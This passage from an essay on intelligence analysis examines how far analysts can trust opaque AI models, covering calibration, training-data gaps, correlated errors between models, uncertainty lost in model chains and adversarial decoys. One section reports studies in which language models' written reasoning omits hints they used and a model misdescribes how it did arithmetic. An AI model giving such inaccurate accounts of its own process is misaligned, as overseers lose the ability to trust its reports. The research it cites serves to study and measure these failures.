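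A "serious" error here could mean one with severe consequences or one that is absurd. If an error could send somebody to prison, that is a reason to demand more evidence before acting, but it doesn't make the software wrong more often. Suppose instead that the image model was right in 999 of 1,000 tests and in the remaining one labeled a swimming pool "launcher", a mistake no trained person would make. Its accuracy is still 99.9%, but the analyst has learned that the model relies on different features than she thought, so she should trust its results less on unfamiliar pictures. Opacity makes this worse because she can't find out which features of the pool led the model to label it a launcher.

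### Are human sources any less opaque?

An experienced imagery specialist may judge that the dark shape is a launcher without being able to say how she did it. She can point to the length and the wheels, but she may have found these reasons afterwards. Analysts accept her judgment because she has been right before, and Durán and Formanek would have them accept a model's output on the same basis.

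A human informant is also opaque, but in a different way. His handler can ask how he knows what he reports, whether he saw it himself and who else was there. She can test his honesty by asking about something she already knows. His motive may be money, revenge or fear, and each suggests a particular way he might mislead her. People have long experience of how other people go wrong, so even a stranger's mistakes are partly predictable.

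Being able to question a human source is an advantage only if someone gets to do it. The Iraqi informant known as Curveball supplied much of the American case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories, and his story was false. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American officers had almost no direct contact with him. He was therefore close to a black box for the analysts in Washington, even though he could in principle be questioned.

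A model has no motives, although its supplier may, and an opponent can exploit patterns in its output. In one respect it is easier to test than a human informant, who would not tolerate endless repeat interviews and would remember the earlier ones. The agency can run the model a thousand times on versions of the same picture, with the vehicle painted out, the trees removed or the shadows reversed. If the model still labels the picture "launcher" with the vehicle painted out, the analyst learns, without looking inside the model, that something other than the vehicle can produce the label.

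Comparing models with human informants doesn't justify lower confidence in models generally. If an agency knows a model's error rates in similar cases and has tested it on altered images, the model may deserve more trust than an informant nobody has met. But a model deserves less trust than an informant with a track record if the agency has only its label and score, with no test results.

### DNA software in court

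Criminal courts have already had to decide how far to trust software that defendants could not examine. A stain at a crime scene may contain DNA from three or four people. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the DNA results if a suspect contributed to the mixture with their probability if an unrelated person did instead. People designed the statistical model behind each program, so a specialist can follow the method in principle. The main dispute was over the source code, which the makers wanted to keep confidential.

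To validate such a program, laboratories mix DNA from known people and check whether it gives high ratios to those who contributed and low ratios to those who didn't. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed the evidence and accepted the method for mixtures of up to three people, provided the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Beyond that it wanted more studies, including some by people unconnected with the developers. It treated whether the software correctly carried out the method as a separate question. In 2018, 31 laboratories responded with pooled STRmix results from 2,825 mixtures of three to six people, though the program's developers were among those reporting them.

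Validation of this kind establishes how well a program works and for which mixtures, but in one case access to the code also revealed an undisclosed function. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's laboratory to show a defense expert the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program the laboratory had written. The expert found that the function left some data out of the calculation under certain conditions. The laboratory stood by its program. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code for a defendant's experts.

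Finding such a function doesn't prove that the results were wrong. If the laboratory had validated exactly the version it used, the measured error rates would already include the function's effect. But outsiders can't establish from a validation study alone that the laboratory did this, and a function that runs only under certain conditions may rarely run during a test.

An image model comes with ordinary software that might shrink the picture, discard boxes below a certain score or merge two boxes into one. The analyst's agency should be able to inspect all of this software and confirm that the version in use is the one somebody tested. The agency would learn far less from the model's internal numbers. The courts were dealing mostly with secrecy, which a judge can end by ordering disclosure, but disclosure would not make a neural network readable.

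### Do explanations restore confidence?

McMahon (2024), a senior US intelligence analyst, argues in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that analysts must be able to understand and explain how an AI tool reached its results. McMahon wants agencies to adopt the explainability standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of which is that an explanation must correctly reflect the process that generated the output. This property, called faithfulness, is hard to achieve.

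For images, the usual explanation is a heat map highlighting the parts that supposedly mattered most. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods of making these maps by replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers. Some of the methods still produced much the same maps. Such a map mostly traces the outlines in the picture, so an analyst who saw the vehicle highlighted in red would be falsely reassured.

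Language models can write out their reasoning, but what they write can omit or misstate how they reached the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, added hints about the answer to test questions. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Another Anthropic paper from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how a smaller model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation instead described the school method of carrying the one.

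Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave models hints that took real work to exploit, and the written reasoning nearly always showed the models using them. The difference between easy and hard hints matters more to an analyst than the exact percentages, which may no longer hold because newer models have replaced the ones in these studies. Long reasoning on a hard problem probably reveals a good deal about how the model reached its answer, while three sentences attached to a quick answer may reveal very little.

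An explanation can be useful even if it isn't faithful, provided the analyst can check its claims. If it lists eight wheels and a raised tube on the vehicle, she can look for them in the picture. If she finds them, she has evidence of a launcher whether or not the model used either feature, and her confidence rises because of what she saw. If the picture is too blurred for her to count the wheels, the explanation adds little, however convincing it sounds.

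The same applies to summaries. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that writes only that he drove "evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation. McMahon wants the tool to quote the facts, cite the documents and mark its interpretation as such. An analyst with that output still can't follow the tool's computation, but she can read the surveillance report and decide for herself whether the man was evading surveillance or was lost.

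## How do training-data gaps weaken the evidence?

An analyst can check a model's summary against the original report, but she can't make up for examples missing from the model's training data. A training-data gap is a kind of case that is missing or rare in that data. Using the model on such cases causes a distribution shift, a difference between the cases it was trained or tested on and the cases it is now used to assess.

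Intelligence questions often fall into these gaps, even when developers are careful, because governments ask about new, rare or hidden things that appear in few pictures or texts. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) notes that pictures of pedestrians and streetlights are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Developers therefore increasingly use synthetic training data, which are artificial pictures made from real ones. These can show a vehicle from new angles or in different weather, but they can't easily show a vehicle that nobody has photographed.

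Training text also has gaps. A translation model has far less text to learn from in a little-used language, but it may still produce fluent English. A language model's training text ends on some date, so the model may name an officer as commander after he has lost the post.

A test can easily miss a gap in the training data, because testers often draw on the same supply of pictures as developers. If nobody has pictures of launchers in snow, such pictures will be missing from both the training data and the test, and the test results may still look excellent.

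### A new vehicle

Suppose an opponent introduces a launcher with a short tube under a canvas cover, so that it looks more like a fuel truck than like any launcher in the training data. The image model has only three categories (launcher, fuel truck and other) and may well label it "fuel truck" with a score of 0.92. The model could also label an unfamiliar crane truck "launcher" with the same score.

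The score need not fall for unfamiliar vehicles because the softmax, which turns the model's internal values into scores, uses only the differences between those values:

| | Launcher | Fuel truck | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal values, familiar launcher | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Internal values, unfamiliar crane truck | −1.0 | −3.9 | −4.5 |
| Score in both cases | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The crane truck's internal values are all 5 lower, as might happen if it fitted none of the categories well, but its scores are identical because they depend only on the differences between the values. The training penalty also depends only on those differences, so low values aren't a dependable warning.

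Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, ran a related experiment on radar pictures of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained networks on 30 types at two viewing angles and on the other 10 at only the first, then tested them on all 40 at the second. When the angles were 45° apart, the networks identified the 10 types correctly only 9% of the time and labeled almost 90% of those pictures as one of the other 30 types. They identified those 30 types correctly 69% of the time, so a user could easily have thought that they worked at the second angle. Shaya didn't measure the scores attached to the wrong labels, so the experiment can't show how much confidence the networks assigned to them.

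### A snow-covered site

Snow changes a vehicle's surroundings as well as its appearance. In *SnowyLane* (2025), researchers trained systems to find road lanes in summer pictures, where white roadside posts stand out against green fields. In winter pictures, the posts disappeared against the snow and the systems did worse. In light snow, one measure of accuracy stayed high while another fell by about 90%, so even a test in snow can mislead if it uses the wrong measure.

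Shaya also tested what a new background does. The networks learned from vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, and were then tested in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Some saw the whole picture, some only the vehicle and some only the background:

| What the network saw | Correct in familiar scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
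| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

The networks could often identify a vehicle from the background alone. In new scenes the background caused errors, and removing it raised their accuracy. Telling 40 vehicle types apart is harder than telling a launcher from a fuel truck, so the launcher model might lose less accuracy in new scenes.

Suppose snow lowers the launcher model's detection rate from 90% to 60% and raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%. A report then raises the probability of a launcher from the 10% prior to 18%, instead of to 67%. The model may still give the report a score of 0.92.

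### How far do accuracy and scores come apart?

The Air Force found an extreme case when it tested an experimental program for recognizing missiles. The program had been trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then was tested on data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson told a Defense One audience that the program was right about 25% of the time but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". These figures come from his remarks, and the article reporting them doesn't give the number of pictures.

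*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) has since measured the same problem more carefully. It tested 16 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for a simpler classifier to use, on four sets of satellite and aerial pictures. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear pictures to 34% at the third of five levels of simulated cloud and 15% at the fifth. The lost accuracy matters less than the confidence scores, which didn't fall to match, because nobody could classify land under complete cloud. For encoders that had learned from satellite or aerial pictures, the expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.03 on clear pictures to 0.40 at the third level.

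The usual corrections didn't solve this. Temperature scaling, fitted on clear pictures, left the error at 0.40. Another type of classifier roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures. A buyer also couldn't choose a safe model from its results on clear pictures, because the encoders' calibration ranking on those pictures was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud (rank correlation 0.07). Most buyers wouldn't even have those results, since Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on models for satellite data and found no calibration measure in any of them.

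*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that neural networks' calibration on ordinary photographs doesn't carry over to distorted ones. Groups of independently trained networks were the most robust in those tests. In the satellite study, such groups helped only partly, perhaps because all five members shared one encoder and differed only in the final classifier.

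Real shifts in data can reduce a model's performance less than simulated cloud does. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) compared eight models for satellite data on familiar data and on data from new places, periods, scales and sensors. The models consistently did around 20% worse on the new data, whatever their size or training. Military Times reports a larger drop for Project Maven, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, but under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times doesn't give the analysts' accuracy in those conditions, which would also be lower. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front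 of jungle instead of dusty ground. The algorithms also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets.

An analyst therefore can't lower her confidence in a model's output by a standard amount when conditions are unfamiliar. This also applies to language models, whose calibration varies with the kind of question.

### Do 91% of models get worse with time?

The often-repeated claim that 91% of AI models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which tested four standard types of model on 32 data series. The models predicted the next day's weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the closing prices of 11 shares. In each simulated deployment, a model learned from one year of data and made predictions for a randomly chosen later period. The researchers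 compared its error in that period with its error just after training, and reported degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model type and series.

None of these models recognized objects in pictures or wrote text. Of the 32 series, 26 came from airports and shares, so the combinations amount to far fewer than 128 independent tests. Vela and colleagues don't say how much worse a model had to become to be counted in the 91%, so that figure may include small declines as well as collapses. Some models stayed accurate for years. On one series, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a simple linear model trained on the same data did not.

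The figure is a reason to ask when someone last tested a model, but the analyst can't use it to work out how much accuracy a two-year-old image model has lost. Another result in the paper is more relevant to her problem. A neural network trained on three months of weather instead of a full year had errors with a much stronger yearly cycle and higher peaks. An image model trained on summer pictures might likewise get worse every winter and recover every spring.

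### Can software flag an unfamiliar picture?

The simplest method is to set aside pictures with low scores. This works on clear pictures, because low-scoring answers are wrong more often. But in tests by Lehmann and colleagues, discarding the least certain 10% of answers stopped improving accuracy as the cloud thickened. Ovadia and colleagues found that most methods gave high scores even to pictures outside the categories the network was trained to recognize.

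Other detectors use the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from a picture, instead of the score. One approach measures the distance from this list to those of the nearest training pictures, and flags the new picture if the distance exceeds a threshold. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* presents TARDIS, a detector for satellite data that works with an already trained model. According to the paper, earlier methods either needed examples of the unfamiliar data or made the model worse at its main task. Radar researchers have also built classifiers that can output "unknown". *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) reviews several of them.

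These detectors can miss unfamiliar objects and flag familiar ones. A detector may fail to flag a new launcher in a familiar desert, because most of the picture is ordinary and the model has never had to represent what makes this launcher different. It may also flag a well-known launcher seen by a new camera, even though the model would recognize it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the new launchers but also flags more of the well-known ones. Lehmann and colleagues also found that when images were corrupted, the representations of encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures changed less than those of other encoders, although their accuracy fell about as much. A detector that relies on such changes could miss the loss of accuracy.

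Shaya suggests a much simpler check for known differences. The satellite's viewing angle is recorded, so software can compare it with the nearest angle in the training data for each vehicle type and pass the picture to an analyst if the difference is large. In Shaya's tests, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The check doesn't require a better model, but someone has to know which angles were in the training data.

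### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one, with an error rate the user chooses. *Personalised Uncertainty Quantification in Artificial Intelligence*, which discusses a paper by Alan Turing Institute researchers, describes it as a promising way to keep uncertainty within guaranteed bounds.

Suppose the agency wants sets that omit the correct answer only 10% of the time. It takes 19 pictures whose contents it has established, and notes the score the model gave to the correct category in each. In 17 of them this score was at least 0.40, and in the other two it was 0.30 and 0.08. The agency takes the second-lowest score, 0.30, as its cutoff. For a new picture, the set then contains every category that scores at least 0.30:

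| Picture | Launcher | Fuel truck | Other | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Launcher |
| Blurred | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Launcher or fuel truck |

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new picture is of the same kind as the other 19, the score of its correct category is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are ranked. The set omits the correct answer only if that score is below 0.30, which puts it in one of the two lowest places. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%, averaged over the samples of 19 pictures the agency might have drawn. The method works even if the model is opaque and its scores are uncalibrated.

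The argument fails if the new picture is of a different kind. Suppose all 19 pictures came from the desert, and in snow the model gives the correct category a score below 0.30 in 40% of pictures. The sets for snowy pictures will then omit the correct category 40% of the time, four times the stated rate. If the model always labels the new launcher "fuel truck" with a score of 0.92, the set will be wrong every time, and it will look precise because it contains only one category. The agency could use pictures from snowy sites to choose a new cutoff, which would restore the guarantee there, but many of the sets might then contain all three categories and be of little use.

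Even without a shift, the 10% is an average over all pictures, so the error rate in woodland could be much higher. The Turing researchers list guarantees for individual cases as a remaining challenge. The chance that a report of a launcher is wrong also depends on how common launchers are, so it may not be 10%.

### Gaps the analyst knows of

If the developer discloses that the training data contain no snow, the analyst can include the gap in her estimate. Suppose she thinks snow is equally likely to leave the model's detection and false-alarm rates unchanged or to worsen them to the 60% and 30% assumed above. She then expects a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 17.5%, so a report raises the probability of a launcher from 10% to 32%.

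Her confidence should be low, because a test in snow would move the 32% either up to 67% or down to 18%. She can say so in the assessment and name the test. Forty pictures of snowy sites without launchers would help, since a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about two false alarms and a 30% rate about twelve. Pictures of launchers in snow are harder to get, but they matter less once the model has reported a launcher. The probability would still be 57% if snow lowered only the detection rate, but 25% if it raised only the false-alarm rate.

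New equipment weakens the evidence mainly when the model detects nothing. For familiar launchers, a report of no detection lowers the probability that one is present from 10% to about 1%. Suppose instead that any launcher at the site would be of a new type, which the model flags no more often than it flags an empty site. The same report then leaves the probability at 10%. An analyst who wrote "almost certainly no launcher" would be mistaking the model's inability to recognize the new type for evidence that no launcher is there.

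### Gaps the developer does not disclose

If the developer won't describe the training data, the analyst can't limit her caveat to one condition, such as snow. The gap might instead involve the vehicle, the camera or the region, or there might be no relevant gap. She also can't use the developer's test results to support a judgment about conditions she knows nothing of, so her confidence should be lower wherever her own agency hasn't tested the model. Secrecy isn't evidence that the model is bad, so it gives her no reason to subtract a few points from every estimate. Where the model is untested, her likelihood should reflect the error rates she would expect from a model with no record in such cases.

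If the agency has tested the model on enough pictures like hers, the missing information matters much less, provided the developer can't have used those pictures in training. Pictures from after the model's delivery would meet that condition. Each gap calls for its own document and its own test:

| Possible gap | Document that would reveal it | Local test |
|---|---|---|
| Season or terrain | Number of training pictures by season, terrain and region | Pictures of snowy sites whose contents are known |
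| Vehicle type | List of types, with the number of pictures of each | Pictures of the new type, if any exist |
| Camera or angle | Sensors and viewing angles in the training data | Pictures from the satellite now in use |
| Time | End date of the data and a history of updates | Recent pictures whose contents are known |
| Language | Amount of training text in the language and dialect | A linguist's own translation of a sample of calls |
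| Reliance on surroundings | Results with the vehicle or the background masked | The same test on local pictures |

Documentation of training data can also be incomplete. MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles, has been public since the late 1990s, and neural networks can identify most of its vehicles from the background alone. Shaya notes that the collection details that might explain this are still not public.

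For British intelligence, Hughes and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and a formal accreditation program that would check a system's robustness and transparency and require a record of its biases. They would leave it to the organization using a system to assure it for a specific problem. That makes sense for the launcher model, because a national certificate is unlikely to cover every kind of site. But the certificate should at least list the seasons, sensors and vehicle types that the tests covered, so that the analyst can see whether they included snow.

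## How should errors nobody has found yet count?

A certificate can list the seasons, sensors and vehicle types that somebody thought to test. The model may also make kinds of errors that nobody has noticed. The analyst can't measure how often these occur, but she can work out how common one could plausibly be without having appeared in her tests.

### What clean tests prove

Suppose the image model raises no false alarms on 300 launcher-free pictures. If its true false-alarm rate were *f*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1% that chance is about 5%, so any higher rate would make the result surprising. In general, after *n* independent tests without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The bound falls to about 0.1% after 3,000 error-free tests, but it never reaches zero however many tests are run.

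How much the remaining 1% matters depends on the job. If the model searches 10,000 empty sites, a 1% rate means 100 false alarms.

An analyst who put the observed false-alarm rate of 0% into Bayes' rule would get a 100% chance of a launcher, and no later evidence could lower it. If she starts by treating every false-alarm rate as equally plausible, as in the earlier calculation, her expected rate after 300 clean tests is 1/302, or 0.33%. With the usual 10% prior and 90% detection rate, a report then makes a launcher 97% likely.

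The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 300 pictures show only ten sites, and the model's mistakes depend on the site, the agency has in effect run only ten tests. The bound is then 26% (3/*n* is too rough for so few tests). Pictures that developers used to find and fix mistakes don't count as tests, because a clean second run shows only that the fixes worked on those pictures. The bound applies only to cases like the ones tested.

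### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

An agency that runs a second model may still miss unknown errors in the first, because both models may make the same ones. Two image models that analyze the same satellite picture may have been trained on similar pictures labeled by the same people. If one classifies a pipe on a trailer as a launcher, the other may well do so too. Agreement between a satellite picture and an intercepted call is stronger evidence of a launcher, because whatever makes the picture misleading is unlikely to affect the call as well.

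Take two models, A and B, that both have the detection rate of 90% and the false-alarm rate of 5% from the launcher example. Of 1,000 sites, 100 have launchers. Both models detect 81 of these, assuming that their detections are independent. The result then depends on how often B repeats A's false alarms:

| | Both report, launcher present | Both report, no launcher | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
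| Independent errors | 81 | 2.25 | 97% |
| B repeats 60% of A's false alarms | 81 | 27 | 75% |

A's report alone gives a probability of 67%. B's report has a likelihood ratio of 18 if the errors are independent. If B repeats 60% of A's false alarms, the ratio is only 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, and B's agreement adds only eight points. If B repeated 90% of them, its agreement would add nothing, because B would be as likely to agree with a false alarm as with a correct report.

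B is more useful when it disagrees with A than when it agrees. Even with the correlated errors, if A reports something and B doesn't confirm it, the probability is 33%, about half what A's report alone would give.

### How correlated are the errors of real models?

Most of the measurements come from language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 multiple-choice questions) and Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On average, the answers matched 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 33% and 13% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

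Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, whereas the 60% in the launcher example is how often B is wrong when A is. On a yes-or-no question two wrong answers always match, so Kim and colleagues' measure would be 100% for any pair of launcher models. Models can also easily agree more often than they would by choosing at random, since some wrong options are more plausible than others.

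Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. Accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. An agency that buys its second model from a different supplier therefore has no guarantee that the two models' errors will be independent.

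*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often models err together when judging which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that they always erred together). If the false alarms of two launcher models had that correlation, B would repeat about 58% of A's. Judging text is a different task from finding launchers, but this result suggests that the assumed 60% is not extreme.

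Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

> effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The researchers also made ten judges by giving each of five smaller models two different instructions. The correlation between these judges' errors was only 0.21, but the ten were still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges.

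The effective number describes how much independent information the votes contain, but it does not predict how often the majority is right. Adding smaller models to the three leading ones raised the effective number, yet the majority vote of the leading three alone was more accurate on the main test. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key to simulate a group of judges failing together. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 while the majority became less reliable, so an agency that looked only at the average correlation would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

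Models that interpret images have the same problem. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 of them, from eight families, on questions about images. On one large set of questions, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Correlation was higher within a family (0.67) than between families (0.53), but the difference is small, so choosing unrelated models would help only somewhat. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it.

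A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes didn't show which one. A unanimous answer can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six more, 36 of them did.

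Asking one model many times doesn't remove the errors it shares with other models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities. Each model's repeated answers scattered independently around its own average, so averaging more of them would reduce the effect of that scatter. But the models' averages tended to be wrong on the same items and in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 on the more robust measures.

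Agreement between models is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that voting can succeed despite substantial correlation if correct answers match while wrong answers vary. Two models that both report "launcher" may share a mistake. If both read the same six-digit number on the side of the vehicle, a shared mistake is less likely, though both could still misread a smudged 3 as an 8.

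The agency can measure the overlap between its own two models by running both on the same launcher-free pictures, but it needs a lot of them. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 400 pictures yield about 20 false alarms from A. If B repeats 12 of those, the estimated overlap is 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. Across that interval, the probability of a launcher after two reports falls from 83% to 69%.

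People also have to supply the correct answers for such a test. Kim and colleagues found that when one model marks another's answers, it overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A test marked by a model may therefore find no errors simply because both models make the same ones.

### When one model's output feeds another

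Models in a chain can fail to pass on uncertainty, as well as share errors. Suppose a launcher is 67% likely given the image model's report. A language model then writes in a summary that "a launcher is at the site", and another model draws conclusions from the summary. Say the chance that a missile unit has moved into the area is 90% if there is a launcher and 10% if there isn't. The chance that the unit is preparing to fire is 80% if it has moved in and 10% if it hasn't.

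| Conclusion | Uncertainty carried forward | Each earlier conclusion treated as fact |
|---|---|---|
| A launcher is at the site | 67% | 67% |
| A missile unit has moved in | 63% | 90% |
| The unit is preparing to fire | 54% | 80% |

Even if every model in this chain were perfectly calibrated for the input it received, the last figure would still be 26 points too high.

This failure gets its name from *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A model usually passes on only its decision, such as a label, a search query or a sentence, and not the alternatives it nearly chose, so a near-tie and an easy decision can produce the same sentence. In the paper's tests, adding a signal of the uncertainty made the receiving models less overconfident, but the experiments are small and the paper mainly argues for a position. Shi and colleagues would prefer to pass on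 part of the model's internal state, which carried more information about its uncertainty than a score or a written explanation did. They acknowledge that people would find this harder to interpret, and it wouldn't help an analyst who has to explain her confidence level to a commander.

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey by Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), concludes that later oversight can't restore an uncertainty signal lost between two software components. Even an analyst who carefully reviews the result at the end of the chain would therefore have to go back to the image model's own output, if the agency has kept it. Exact calculation is also difficult for real systems. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (2025), a paper on software for particle physics, separates the uncertainty a model adds from the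 uncertainty it inherits from the previous model, but it found no existing theory for chains of deep-learning models.

Chains can create false corroboration too. If the analyst counts the image model's label and the summary based on it as two independent reports, she will raise the probability to 97% when it should stay at 67%. Hughes and colleagues describe a slower version in which a biased model influences what an agency collects. If the image model is biased toward sites with sheds, the agency may photograph more sheds, and a model trained on the new pictures may repeat the mistake with higher confidence.

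People made errors of this kind long before they had such models. The US Senate committee that investigated the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons found that analysts had built assessments on earlier judgments without including the uncertainties of those judgments, a practice it called "layering", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. The committee found this in only "a few significant instances", according to its conclusions as reproduced by the Acronym Institute. A chain of models could make the same error in every report within seconds.

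### When somebody is looking for the errors

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the next case is drawn at random from the same kind of cases the agency tested. That assumption fails when an opponent who knows the model's weak points puts out decoys. Suppose he puts them at a fifth of the empty sites, and the model labels a decoy "launcher" 90% of the time. The false-alarm rate across all empty sites rises from 5% to 22%, and the probability that a reported launcher is real falls from 67% to 31%.

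An adversary can also exploit the model's misses. If the model overlooks one launcher in ten because of a certain kind of netting, he can buy more of that netting.

To find such weaknesses, he might test his decoys on his own copy of a commercial model, or put them out and watch which sites attract attention. Decoys fool human specialists too, but specialists differ, and one may notice what the others missed. Every copy of a model makes the same mistake on the same picture, so a trick that works once will probably work at a hundred sites. If a second model shares the weakness, the trick may fool it too.

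An agency can have its own staff attack the model before an opponent does. This tests the model's resistance to deception better than another thousand ordinary pictures would. But the staff's attacks aren't a random sample of what an opponent will try, so the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply even if every attack fails. Hughes and colleagues mention adversarial training as one way to make models more robust. In adversarial training, developers add deliberately misleading examples to the training data. Their study didn't cover attacks on intelligence models, which they recommended as a subject for future research.

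If the analyst has reason to think that a fifth of the empty sites have decoys, she should include that figure in the likelihood. She should also have less confidence in her judgment, because the opponent can put out more decoys next week.

### Should the possibility of unknown errors cap confidence?

Some errors will survive any amount of testing. One response would be to cap confidence at, say, moderate for any judgment that rests mainly on an opaque model. The argument for this cap is that test records leave out the errors that testing missed, and that analysts under pressure tend to treat errors they can't name as impossible. One undiscovered error in a widely used model could also affect many judgments at once.

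Hughes and colleagues don't propose a cap. But the 16 senior British officials in an exercise they ran generally thought that AI-derived intelligence could start an investigation but could not by itself justify high-stakes action. This view restricts how officials use a judgment without limiting how much confidence it deserves.

Opponents of a cap can reply that human analysis has unknown errors too. The Senate committee found that "group think" had led analysts, collectors and managers to presume that Iraq had active weapons programs. The Los Angeles Times reports that they assumed sources who denied this were lying or didn't know. These correlated human errors went undiscovered until after the invasion. If the possibility of such errors justified a cap, no judgment by anyone could have high confidence, and the rating would give readers no information. A cap also disregards test results.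 A model with 3,000 clean tests at varied sites would have the same maximum rating as a model with none, and the agency would have less reason to test either.

A calculation shows what each side gets right. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that sites like this one trigger an undiscovered error mode, in which the model raises a false alarm half the time. Its detection rate stays at 90%. After a report, the probability of a launcher is:

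| Clean tests | No allowance for an unknown error mode | 5% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 99.7% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

Supporters of a cap are right that more tests of the same kind can't remove the problem, because the probability can't rise above 80% however many tests are clean. But this ceiling limits the likelihood, and it depends on the 5% chance of an unknown error mode. If that chance were 1%, the probability after 300 clean tests would be 92%. If it were 20%, the probability would be 49%. An analyst who guessed the 5% therefore has good reason for low confidence, while one who took it from a long record does not, and applying the same cap to both would hide that difference.

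To build such a record, an agency would have to note each time it used a tested model at a new kind of site, and whether later checks revealed an unexpected mistake. The sample size is the number of these deployments, not the number of pictures, so after ten deployments without a surprise, the upper bound on the rate of surprises is still 26%. The agency would need the same record for human analysts working on the same questions, with a separate count of cases in which an opponent was trying to deceive them.

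If high-confidence judgments based on tested models turned out wrong more often than high-confidence judgments by people, the agency would have grounds for a cap on that type of model. If they did no worse, a cap would waste good evidence. The record needed to make this comparison will grow slowly. In the meantime, a cap is a sensible default for a newly introduced model, provided the agency says in advance what evidence would lead it to lift the cap.

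## Do people mistake a model's certainty for strong evidence?

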